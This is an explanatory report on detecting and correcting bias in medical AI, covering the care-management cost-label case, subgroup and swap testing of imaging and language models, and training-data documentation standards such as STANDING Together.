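# Can Interpretability and Training-Data Transparency Detect and Correct Bias in Medical AI?

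## Bias in medical AI and the argument for transparency

A medical AI model is software that takes information about a patient (an X-ray, a set of blood results, a year of insurance claims) and returns a prediction, such as the chance of a disease or a score for how much care the patient will need. Hospitals use these models to help read scans and to decide which patients get a place in a care program with limited room. A model is biased if its errors or recommendations differ systematically between patient groups in ways that medical need does not justify. For example, a model that misses more heart attacks in women than in men is biased, but one that recommends more prostate checks for men than for women is not, because medical need justifies the difference.

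Many researchers and regulators hold that transparency is the way to deal with bias in medical AI. They argue that opening up the training data and the model will reveal bias, which developers can then fix. This argument combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

### How bias gets into a model

Developers train a model on records of past patients. Each record contains inputs, such as age or an image, and a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model is supposed to predict. Training software runs the model on a record, compares the prediction with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the prediction a little closer to the label. It repeats this over the whole collection, often many times. Developers then test the finished model on records they held back. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a pattern makes medical sense, so the model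 can learn any pattern that predicts the label in those records.

Bias enters medical AI in three main ways. Developers may choose a label that poorly represents what clinicians care about. If a hospital wants to know who is sick but the model predicts medical bills, it will miss sick people who get little treatment. The records may also include too few patients from some group. *Embedded transparency in artificial intelligence* (Blom and Pani, 2026) cites research in which participants in Alzheimer's drug trials were a median 94.7% White, so a model trained on those trials would have little data on anyone else. Finally, the model may learn a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. In UW News' *Transparency in medical AI systems is vital, UW researchers say* (2025), Su-In Lee of the University of Washington describes COVID-19 models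 that relied on text marks in the corners of chest X-rays.

When a group has few patients in the test data, an overall error rate can hide how poorly a model performs for them. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test patients come from one group and 50 from another, and the model is wrong for 4% of the larger group and 24% of the smaller. The model makes 38 errors in the larger group and 12 in the smaller, so its developers can truthfully report an error rate of 5%. Outsiders often cannot check who was in the data. Of 141 AI-based diabetes interventions in a review that Blom and Pani cite, only 7.1% (about ten) reported participants' race or ethnicity. Among those, participants were on average 69.5% White, but readers can infer very little from that figure about how well the other 130 or so interventions work for any group.

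Leaving race out of the inputs is a limited safeguard against bias, because other inputs act as *proxies*, variables that carry information about another variable, as a postcode does about race. It also does not correct a skewed label.

### The care-management algorithm

The best example of this comes from ordinary hospital administration. Many US health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to rank patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used.

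Ideally, such a tool would estimate how much each patient would gain from the program, which is a hard causal question. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), written for economics students at MIT, explains that developers avoid this question by assuming that the people with the greatest needs will benefit the most. This assumption turns the problem into one of pure prediction, but developers still have to choose a number to represent need. This manufacturer chose total medical spending. The choice was understandable because insurers record spending carefully, sicker people generally cost more, and the program was partly meant to save money.

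The algorithm used a year of insurance claims (age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications, detailed costs) to produce a risk score for the following year. It excluded race. At the academic hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the program, and primary care doctors were prompted to consider it for patients who scored above the 55th.

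Obermeyer and colleagues obtained scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. They linked the scores to the patients' health records and insurance claims, and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia at equal scores. The researchers calculated from earlier studies that the difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

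What makes the case so instructive is that the algorithm passed the test its makers would naturally have set. That test is calibration, which asks whether patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome whatever group they belong to. If R is the score and Y the outcome, calibration requires

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

When Y is cost, the two sides roughly match. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. When Y is health, the two sides are far apart. Both results are possible because Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain that gap. The study's proposed explanations include transportation, jobs, child care, mistrust of the health system, and how doctors perceive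 Black patients. Whatever the causes, a score that predicted spending accurately would underestimate how sick Black patients were relative to White patients.

### What changing the label achieved

To estimate how many Black patients the algorithm was keeping out, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the share of Black patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase, reported in the paper's abstract, measures the size of the gap, not the result of a fix. The swaps depend on knowing how sick each patient turned out to be, which is information no model has in advance.

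To test a realistic repair, they trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's own data and tested them on the remaining third. All three used the same training method and excluded race from the inputs, and they differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The table shows which patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
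|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled, from 14.1% to 26.7%, with a label that measured health. With this label, the model captured more of the total illness but less of the total cost, which is a drawback only for someone who cares mainly about spending.

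The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which reran the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found the same thing. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

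The researchers had the inputs, the scores, and the patients' later health and costs, and they knew which label the manufacturer had used. They did not have to trace how the trained model turned a list of claims into a score. When they write of understanding the algorithm's "inner workings", they mean its data and objective. Looking inside the model might not have helped much, because someone who understood every number in it would have found a competent predictor of cost.

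### The case for transparency

Chanwoo Kim, Soham Gadgil and Su-In Lee, computer scientists at the University of Washington, argued in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering* in September 2025 that transparency should be a key standard for deploying medical AI. They told UW News that biased or wrong outputs can determine a patient's health outcome, and that dealing with them depends on openness about a model's data, training and testing. Kim argues that checking a model for bias has to start with its training data, because examining the data can reveal both the sources of the bias and ways to reduce it.

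Lee adds a second route, explainable AI, a set of methods for showing which factors led to an output. Lee's example is a bank that scores a loan applicant and can report how much age, occupation or credit history affected the score. Gadgil doubts that developers will do any of this voluntarily, because a model that performs well on standard benchmarks will probably find buyers anyway. Gadgil would like regulation to give developers a reason to invest in openness.

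"Transparency" here covers two different activities. Data transparency means disclosing where the training data came from, whom it describes, how people labeled it and what is missing. Model transparency, which researchers call interpretability, means studying how the model turns inputs into outputs. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* makes a similar distinction between how a tool makes decisions and how people govern it, and places data sources and audits under governance. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* adds a further level, logs of what a system does once it is in use.

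Interpretability and training-data transparency reveal different problems. A hospital could have learned from a one-line statement about the data that its care-management software predicted cost. The developers of the COVID-19 models presumably did not know that their models relied on text marks, so a similar statement would not have revealed it. Researchers exposed the care-management algorithm's bias by comparing its scores with patients' actual health, which is a test of the model's results and strictly neither interpretability nor data transparency.

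### Four links

For transparency to help patients in the way its advocates expect, four things have to be true:

1. Bias leaves a trace in the data or in the model.
2. Someone can find the trace.
3. Developers can then correct the bias.
4. Patients are better off as a result.

Any of these can fail while the others hold.

Evidence of bias may be missing because nobody recorded the relevant facts. If a dataset has no column for ethnicity, even a careful reader can't tell from it which patients get worse predictions. Or the evidence may appear only when someone compares the model with outside information, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with health records.

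Even when a source of bias is visible, someone has to recognize it as a problem. People in the industry knew that these algorithms predicted cost and thought it normal. Obermeyer and colleagues note that when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, including this one, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Blom and Pani instead blame the delay on the algorithm's opacity to its users. They argue that mandatory transparency would have prevented the harm, though they concede that an analysis of outputs exposed the bias and that this is a single case. (Pani holds shares in NetraMark, which develops an explainable AI platform for clinical trials.) Their claim about prevention seems too strong, since the use of cost was already known in the industry. Their distinction between disclosure and transparency is more convincing. A company that posts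 a document in a repository has disclosed something, but it has been transparent only if a clinician or an ethics committee can use that document to question the decisions that affect them.

Runquist (2026) acknowledges in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that the evidence on racial bias in US health care AI is deepest for bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. A lack of findings about a group may only mean that nobody has checked.

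Correction went unusually smoothly in the care-management case because the same records contained a better label and the manufacturer cooperated. In other cases it may be unclear who is responsible for correction, which Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls an "accountability vacuum". There is also a mathematical obstacle. When a disease is more common in one group than another, a risk score generally cannot meet three conditions at once: calibration for both groups, the same average score for the sick members of each group, and the same average score for the healthy members of each group. Developers who remove one disparity may therefore create another, and somebody has to decide which matters more. Blom and Pani accept this, and claim only that transparency makes such trade-offs visible and open to challenge.

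The algorithm's scores reach patients through doctors, who did little to make up for its bias. Of the patients who enrolled in the program, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. Adding explanations for doctors may not close that gap. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* cites a meta-analysis of people working with AI in general that found no significant benefit from explanations. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to see the corrected label in a future version of the product. Their 84% figure is the reduction in how much sicker Black patients had to be than White patients to get the same score. They did not measure whether anyone's diabetes or blood pressure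 improved.

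## Testing a model's results by patient group

The most direct way to check a medical model for bias is a *subgroup test*, which runs the model on patients whose outcomes are known and compares its errors across groups. The tester needs the model's predictions, the outcomes and a record of which patients belong to which group, but does not need to see inside the model, so a hospital can test a product even if its maker discloses nothing. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the care-management algorithm in much the same way. Interpretability is worth adding to a bias check only if it finds problems that a subgroup test misses or finds the same problems sooner.

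### Which errors to compare

Take a model that either flags a patient as sick or does not. Two common measures start from the patient's true condition:

sensitivity = P(flagged | sick) = sick patients flagged ÷ all sick patients

false-positive rate = P(flagged | healthy) = healthy patients flagged ÷ all healthy patients

Calibration starts from the prediction instead. For a model that only flags or doesn't flag, it requires P(sick | flagged) to be the same in both groups, and P(sick | not flagged) too. An invented model tested on two groups shows why these measures conflict when one group has more disease than the other:

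| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sick patients | 200 | 50 |
| Sick patients flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 67% | 30% |

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate match perfectly. But a flagged patient in group A is probably sick and a flagged patient in group B probably isn't, because group B has more healthy people to raise false alarms about and fewer sick people to find. To bring group B up to 67% without missing more of its sick patients, the developers would have to cut its false alarms from 95 to 20. Its false-positive rate would then be 2%, against 10% in group A. In general, if p is the disease rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate,

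P(sick | flagged) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Groups with the same s and f but different p get different values, unless the model never raises a false alarm.

A gap between groups on one of these measures is therefore not proof of bias. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model, one that returns the true probability of disease given its inputs, will generally have different sensitivities in different groups. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are guaranteed to match only if the disease looks the same in both groups, differing only in how common it is, and the model's inputs don't reveal which group a patient belongs to. The paper recommends that testers state their assumptions about why the groups differ, and reweight the test data so that a comparison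 between an older group and a younger one does not simply measure the effect of age.

The sensible choice of measure depends on what the model is for. If it sets the order in which a radiologist reads X-rays, a missed disease delays treatment, so sensitivity matters most.

### How many patients a test needs

If a model catches 32 of the 40 sick patients in a group, its observed sensitivity is 80%, but with a different 40 patients it might have caught 29 or 35. The usual 95% margin of error for a sensitivity s observed in n sick patients is

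1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n),

which comes to about 12 points here. The true sensitivity could be anywhere from 68% to 92%. If the model catches 90% of sick patients in the rest of the population, this test can't show whether the group is worse off. With 400 sick patients the margin falls to about 4 points, and the tester can rule out 90%. Healthy patients don't help with this. If 5% of the group has the disease, finding 400 sick patients takes about 8,000 records.

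In practice, comparisons between patient groups can rest on very few cases. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), which examines whether fairness audits are reproducible, compares sensitivity by race on a diabetes dataset where two groups had 43 and 31 readmissions to predict. With so few readmissions, the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity between two groups can reach 23 percentage points.

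*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) estimates how often a test misses a real gap. The researchers planted the same gap of 0.15 in groups of different sizes, and their method confirmed it in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. They recommend treating an unconfirmed gap as unresolved and suggest looking at other evidence for groups too small to test, such as which features the model uses. Interpretability could help provide that evidence, since finding out which inputs a model relies on should not, in principle, require hundreds of sick patients from every group.

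### Chest X-ray models

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran the classic subgroup test in medical imaging, reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained models on 707,626 chest X-rays from three public collections and measured underdiagnosis, meaning how often each model reported "no finding" for a patient who had a disease. In the collection with the most information about patients, underdiagnosis was more common in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often more common still in patients who belonged to two of these groups.

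The conflict between measures appears in the same study's results. Among patients the model had called healthy, a smaller share of women than men were in fact sick, and a smaller share of younger patients than older ones. The researchers attributed this to disease rates, since few young patients are sick in the first place. By Pfohl and colleagues' reasoning, disease rates might also explain part of the underdiagnosis gap, at least for age. In one of the three collections, men and patients over 80 were instead the most underdiagnosed, but its test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80.

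Some newer models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without a separate label for each disease. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared one of them, CheXzero, with three radiologists on 666 X-rays. On three conditions, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease varied more by sex, age and race than theirs did. On a Spanish collection of X-rays, the gap between men and women was more than 5 points for 31 of 48 findings.

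Some of the margins of error in this study seem too small. The largest gap between the sexes, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, has a reported margin of about 2 points, but the researchers give a count of only 102 for that finding. The usual formula would give a margin well over 10 points. Many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger test set of 22,281 X-rays to check a model that detects enlarged hearts.

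| Patients | Test images | Accuracy | Sensitivity (95% margin) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12,635 | 87% | 43% (±2) | 6% |
| Black | 1,164 | 83% | 60% (±6) | 11% |
| Asian | 2,418 | 86% | 48% (±5) | 7% |
| Men | 13,134 | 88% | 48% (±2) | 6% |
| Women | 9,127 | 87% | 46% (±3) | 7% |

The model catches a larger share of enlarged hearts in Black patients than in any other group, but it also gives them more false alarms. Its accuracy is lowest for Black patients, so accuracy alone would suggest that it serves them worst. Whether the trade-off is good or bad for them depends on what happens after a false alarm. The model also misses about half of the enlarged hearts in most of these groups, which is arguably a bigger problem than any of the gaps between groups.

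In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five open models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, balanced so that every combination of sex and age had the same mix of findings. They found no gap by sex or age after correcting for the number of comparisons, and their test could probably have detected a gap of about 5 points. But two of the models detected none of the 432 collapsed lungs. A model that misses a disease in every patient shows no gap between groups, so testers need to check how high the sensitivity is for each disease as well as whether it is equal across groups.

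### Swap tests for language models

With a language model, testers can do something that is much harder with an X-ray. They can present the same patient twice and change only the stated race, sex or income. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), for example, each test input is an emergency case xᵢ with one phrase cⱼ added,

xᵢⱼ = xᵢ ⊕ cⱼ,

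where the phrase might state that the patient is uninsured or needs an interpreter. The symptoms and vital signs stay the same, so differences in health between groups can't explain a changed answer. Nobody has to know the correct answer either, and testers can write as many cases as they like about people who are rare in hospital records.

Sex and some other patient characteristics affect which diseases are likely, so a model that changes its answer when they are changed is not always biased. For this reason, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which swapped gender and name in 9,346 emergency cases, left out pregnancy and complaints such as prostate and ovarian problems.

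Zack and colleagues (2024) ran an early set of tests on GPT-4, covering medical teaching, diagnosis, treatment plans and judgments about patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports that Zack's team found that GPT-4 did not reflect how conditions are distributed across the population and that it wrote stereotyped patient cases.

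Omar and colleagues published a much larger test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models suggested CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and were more likely to suggest no further testing for low-income patients.

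The effects varied a lot in size. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used 500 cases and 23 groups. For each case, the models answered whether it was urgent, which tests the patient needed, where to treat them, and whether they needed a mental health assessment. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend the mental health assessment for a homeless patient than for the same patient with no background stated. The labels Black, homeless, Native American and transgender each raised the average urgency score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. With hundreds of thousands of answers, even a difference that small can be statistically significant.

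Comparing labeled patients with an unlabeled one also has a weakness. Doctors don't usually mention a patient's sexuality in a note about a broken wrist, so a model may treat the mention itself as a sign that it is relevant. A comparison with a patient described as heterosexual would separate the effect of mentioning sexuality from the effect of which sexuality is mentioned.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, a follow-up on GPT-5, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran 500 emergency cases through the model and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, compared with 41–73% for similar groups with GPT-4o. Medical need would be hard to cite as the explanation, because GPT-5 recommended screening for every patient with these labels, whatever brought them to the emergency department.

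Young and Matthews got a very different result for pain, which US clinicians undertreat in minority patients. In November 2026 they gave 17 models pain cases with eight combinations of race and sex, and compared each answer with the one for a White man. Some cases stated the patient's race and sex. In others a name suggested the patient's race, because models trained to be careful about race might behave differently when it isn't stated. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about one comparison in twenty would look significant even if the models treated everyone alike. Pain ratings were equivalent to within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioids were less precise, and a smaller study in the same paper could not rule out gaps of about 20 points.

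They also measured how often a model changes its answer when the question stays the same. Language models choose their words partly at random, so some answers vary between runs. Young and Matthews cite research in which a clinical AI agent gave different answers to an identical prompt 17.9% of the time when the decision involved controlled substances. If 15% of such answers change when a swap test changes the patient's race, the difference may be only this noise. The differences between models were far larger than any between patients. Depending on the model and its settings, the White male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers. This suggests that a hospital's choice of model could affect a patient's pain treatment more than the patient's race does.

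The two groups' findings conflict less than they seem to. Omar and colleagues found their largest effects for housing and sexuality, which Young and Matthews didn't test, and much smaller effects for race. A February 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, is also consistent with these findings. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that the test used 960 scenarios built from 60 cases that clinicians wrote. The researchers detected no effect of race, gender or barriers to care, but TechBriefly (2026) notes that they could not rule out clinically important differences.

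*Hearsay* (2026) withheld the patient's image from models built to read medical images. The models still produced diagnoses, which varied with the demographic text. Because the models had no image to use, this is about as close as a test of results gets to identifying a cause.

### Causes, unrecorded groups and biased labels

A gap in error rates usually has several possible explanations. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues could only suggest explanations for the gap they found, including doctors' underdiagnosis of the same patients, small samples, and the software that turned radiologists' reports into labels. Each would need a different remedy, and the error rates alone can't show which one caused the gap.

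Subgroup tests also require someone to have recorded the groups. Bissoto and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by using software to sort their X-rays into 15 clusters, based on the model's predictions and a second model's numerical summary of each image. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, compared with 39% to 60% across the recorded groups. Using the predictions to form the clusters exaggerates this range, because a cluster of images that the model called positive will have high sensitivity almost by definition. The researchers also compared AUC, the chance that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and only one cluster's AUC differed significantly. Still, two clusters with similar recorded characteristics differed by 24 points in sensitivity, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

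Biased labels are harder to deal with because the tester treats them as correct. If doctors miss a disease more often in women, and the records list those women as healthy, the tester will count a model as correct when it misses the same cases. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this kind of error from the observed data without knowing how the bias arose.

Flawed labels can also make a trivial gap look important. *False Confidence* (2026) tested software that outlines neck bones in scans. When the researchers replaced the reference outlines with automated ones, a clinically negligible difference between age groups became statistically significant. The automated outlines came from a near-copy of the model under test, so they removed much of the random variation that had hidden the difference.

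*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows the more dangerous case, where bad labels hide a growing gap. The researchers corrupted the reference outlines in a set of face photographs, then measured how well a model's outlines overlapped with the corrupted ones. As they raised the corruption level from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups seemed to shrink from 11.4 to 10.0 points. But the gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the clean outlines, which a real tester wouldn't have.

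## Reading the documentation of the training data

The documentation that comes with a dataset should explain how people made the labels, which helps when a tester cannot see that the labels are wrong. A reviewer can read it quickly, before anyone has trained a model. It can also reveal possible bias against small groups, since a reviewer does not need data on hundreds of sick patients to notice that a dataset comes from a single city. But documentation can only give a reviewer reasons to suspect a bias, and many datasets have very little documentation.

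### What to ask of a dataset

A reviewer first needs counts by age, sex, race and any other characteristic that matters for the disease, and an explanation for any group that is absent. Some absences are harmless, such as that of adults from a collection of children's X-rays, but others result from the way people joined the dataset. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people with impaired mobility, who may be less able to attend the appointment that decides whether they can enter a clinical trial.

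The place and dates of collection matter because medical practice varies. Records from large city hospitals may leave out rural patients, and a new blood test can change the data partway through collection. If the data come from several hospitals, the reviewer should find out which hospital supplied which patients. When most of the sick patients come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, a model can score well just by recognizing the hospital. Lee told UW News that hundreds of COVID-19 X-ray models had reported accuracy close to 100% on some datasets but did much worse on images from other hospitals. A list of sources might have prompted a reviewer to look for a shortcut like the text marks.

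The reviewer wants to know who or what produced the labels, because each source can be wrong for different reasons. Labels may come from a radiologist's opinion, a blood test, software that extracts them from radiologists' reports, or a stand-in such as cost.

Missing values can also point to a bias. Patients who can't afford to travel to appointments have fewer test results in their routine records. Developers often fill such gaps with estimates, and a reviewer should ask how they made them. Data can be biased even when no values are missing. Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a fingertip, overestimate it in people with darker skin, so some patients who are short of oxygen will have normal readings.

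The reviewer should also ask how race and sex got into the records. Patients may have stated them, a receptionist may have guessed, or software may have filled them in. Mistakes here tend to hide gaps. Suppose a model catches 90% of sick patients in group A and 80% in group B, but a fifth of the sick patients recorded as B really belong to A. The sensitivity for recorded group B will be

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 90% = 82%,

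and the gap will look like 8 points instead of 10. Merging small groups into "other" can hide a gap completely, because a good result for one group may cancel out a bad result for another.

### From datasheets to STANDING Together

Several research teams have turned questions like these into standard documents. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets*, modeled on the specification sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet is a list of questions about why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and labeled, and what it is suitable for. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the *model card*, a short document that covers a trained model's intended use, its limits and its performance for different groups. It includes less about the training data than a datasheet does. *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting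 in Ophthalmology* reviewed papers on eye-care models using criteria based on model cards and two other guidelines. The criteria included the developer, version, intended users, inputs and outputs. In 2022, Negar Rostamzadeh and colleagues adapted the datasheet for medical data as *Healthsheet*.

STANDING Together, which builds on both datasheets and Healthsheet, is the most detailed attempt to specify what documentation should contain for finding bias in medical AI. Alderman and colleagues developed it between December 2021 and November 2023. They drew 30 draft items from a review of existing standards and a survey, then ran a Delphi process, in which experts vote on proposals, comment on them, and vote again on revised versions. Online, 194 people completed the first round, 106 the second, and 71 a third, which covered a single item added late. No item received the 75% of votes needed to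 exclude it.

In June 2023, 26 people met in Birmingham, England, and voted under a stricter rule. An item needed 70% of the votes to stay, and a vote didn't count if 10% or more abstained. They removed three items and added one, which left 29.

More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed in some way, but these thresholds meant that only the people who met in Birmingham removed any items. The researchers acknowledge that tired online voters may simply have accepted most items. A consensus also records only what experts believe will help. The study did not test whether reviewers who receive this documentation find more biases than reviewers who don't.

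Eighteen of the items are for dataset creators, who should provide a plain-language summary, explain why they created the dataset, who funded it, where the data came from, and how they chose and combined sources, and report any changes in practice or equipment over time. They should also explain the categories they put people into, report how many entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and identify groups at risk of worse health. Six items deal directly with sources of bias: general limitations, alterations to the data, missing values, measurement, exclusion and labels. The last three cover ethics and governance, patient involvement, and any earlier assessments of bias.

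The other 11 items are for people who build or test a model with the data. They should name in advance the groups that the product might serve badly, report its performance for each group with a margin of error, and then look for gaps in groups they hadn't thought of. They should also report any mismatch between the dataset's purpose and the product's, and plan for the risks they find. Much of this is subgroup testing, and the documentation helps the tester choose the groups. If developers adjust a model to even out its performance across groups, they should say how. Alderman and colleagues decline to endorse any method for doing this because researchers still disagree about which ones are valid.

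Alderman and colleagues don't want the list used as a checklist. They say creators who can't meet an item should explain why, and readers should count an honest account of limitations in a dataset's favor. This is sensible, but it makes compliance hard to measure, because creators can answer an item with a vague paragraph as easily as with a precise one.

Disclosure can also endanger patients. In some countries a record of someone's sexuality could lead to prison or execution, so under the recommendations, creators should publish totals instead of individual records in such cases. A reviewer can then see how many people belong to a group but can't run a subgroup test on them.

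### A worked example

ChestX-ray14, one of the three collections that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used, contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released it to the public in 2017. According to the accompanying notes and announcement, the images are from the NIH's own research hospital, many of the patients had advanced lung disease, and software took the labels for 14 conditions from radiologists' reports. The NIH estimated that the labels were more than 90% accurate. A spreadsheet gives each patient's age and sex but not their race.

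| Possible problem | Could a reader have anticipated it? |
|---|---|
| The model does worse in ordinary clinics | Yes. Every patient came from one research hospital. |
| The data include too few women or older people | Yes, by counting them in the spreadsheet. |
| Labels are wrong | Partly. The notes estimate overall accuracy but not accuracy for each group. |
| The model does worse for some racial groups | No. A reader would learn only that the data can't be used to check. |
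| Radiologists missed more disease in some groups | No. The labels repeat what the radiologists wrote. |
| The model detects a treatment instead of the disease | No. |

The last problem is real. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2020) found that most of the collapsed lungs in its test images from this collection already had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one, who still need a diagnosis. The notes don't mention drains, presumably because their writers didn't know that drains would matter. Documentation can only contain what its writers knew or thought to ask, so it is a poor way to find shortcuts that nobody has noticed yet.

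Public chest X-ray datasets usually leave out race. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), only 17% of 23 such datasets reported race or ethnicity.

### How much developers disclose

Commercial products often come with less documentation than ChestX-ray14. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) examined what manufacturers had made public about 14 medical AI products. They specified the model's inputs and outputs for all 14, but disclosed where the training data came from for only five, when it was collected for three, how people had labeled it for three, and which machines had produced it for two. AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* reports on a search for information about 24 dementia products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized between 2015 and 2024. For 12 of them, researchers found nothing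 about the training or validation data in either the FDA's summaries or peer-reviewed papers.

Most other counts cover the patients in a product's tests, which helps in judging the tests but reveals little about the training data. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent count in radiology, covering 545 published studies of 252 commercial products. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 also gave the product's results for each group. Only eight gave both for race or ethnicity. Neither newer studies nor those funded by the manufacturer were significantly more likely to report results by group. One researcher searched for and selected the studies, so the counts may be slightly off.

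Walston and colleagues also calculated how much an overall figure can conceal. If a product's overall sensitivity is S and a group makes up a share x of the sick patients, the lowest possible sensitivity for that group is

1 − (1 − S)/x,

or zero if the result is negative. This assumes that every missed patient belongs to the group. For one chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%, and women making up 47% of patients, the sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. Asian patients typically made up 14% of a dataset, so the same overall figure is compatible with the product missing the disease in all of them. Nobody suspects anything that extreme, and the researchers used each group's share of all patients because they lacked its share of the sick ones. Still, an overall result rules out very little for a small group.

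The FDA's public summaries of AI-enabled medical devices used to contain very little demographic information, and now contain more. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) found that 43.5% of the summaries for 168 devices authorized in 2024 reported patients' sex, and 15.5% reported their race or ethnicity. It cites a review of 692 earlier devices in which only 3.6% reported race or ethnicity. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain et al., 2025) found that summaries gave separate results for different groups for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared from 2021 to mid-2023.

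Developers also now report more often where they ran their tests. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to read 1,227 FDA summaries. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. The model's answers on this point matched those of human readers about 85% of the time, which suggests that software could do some of this reading.

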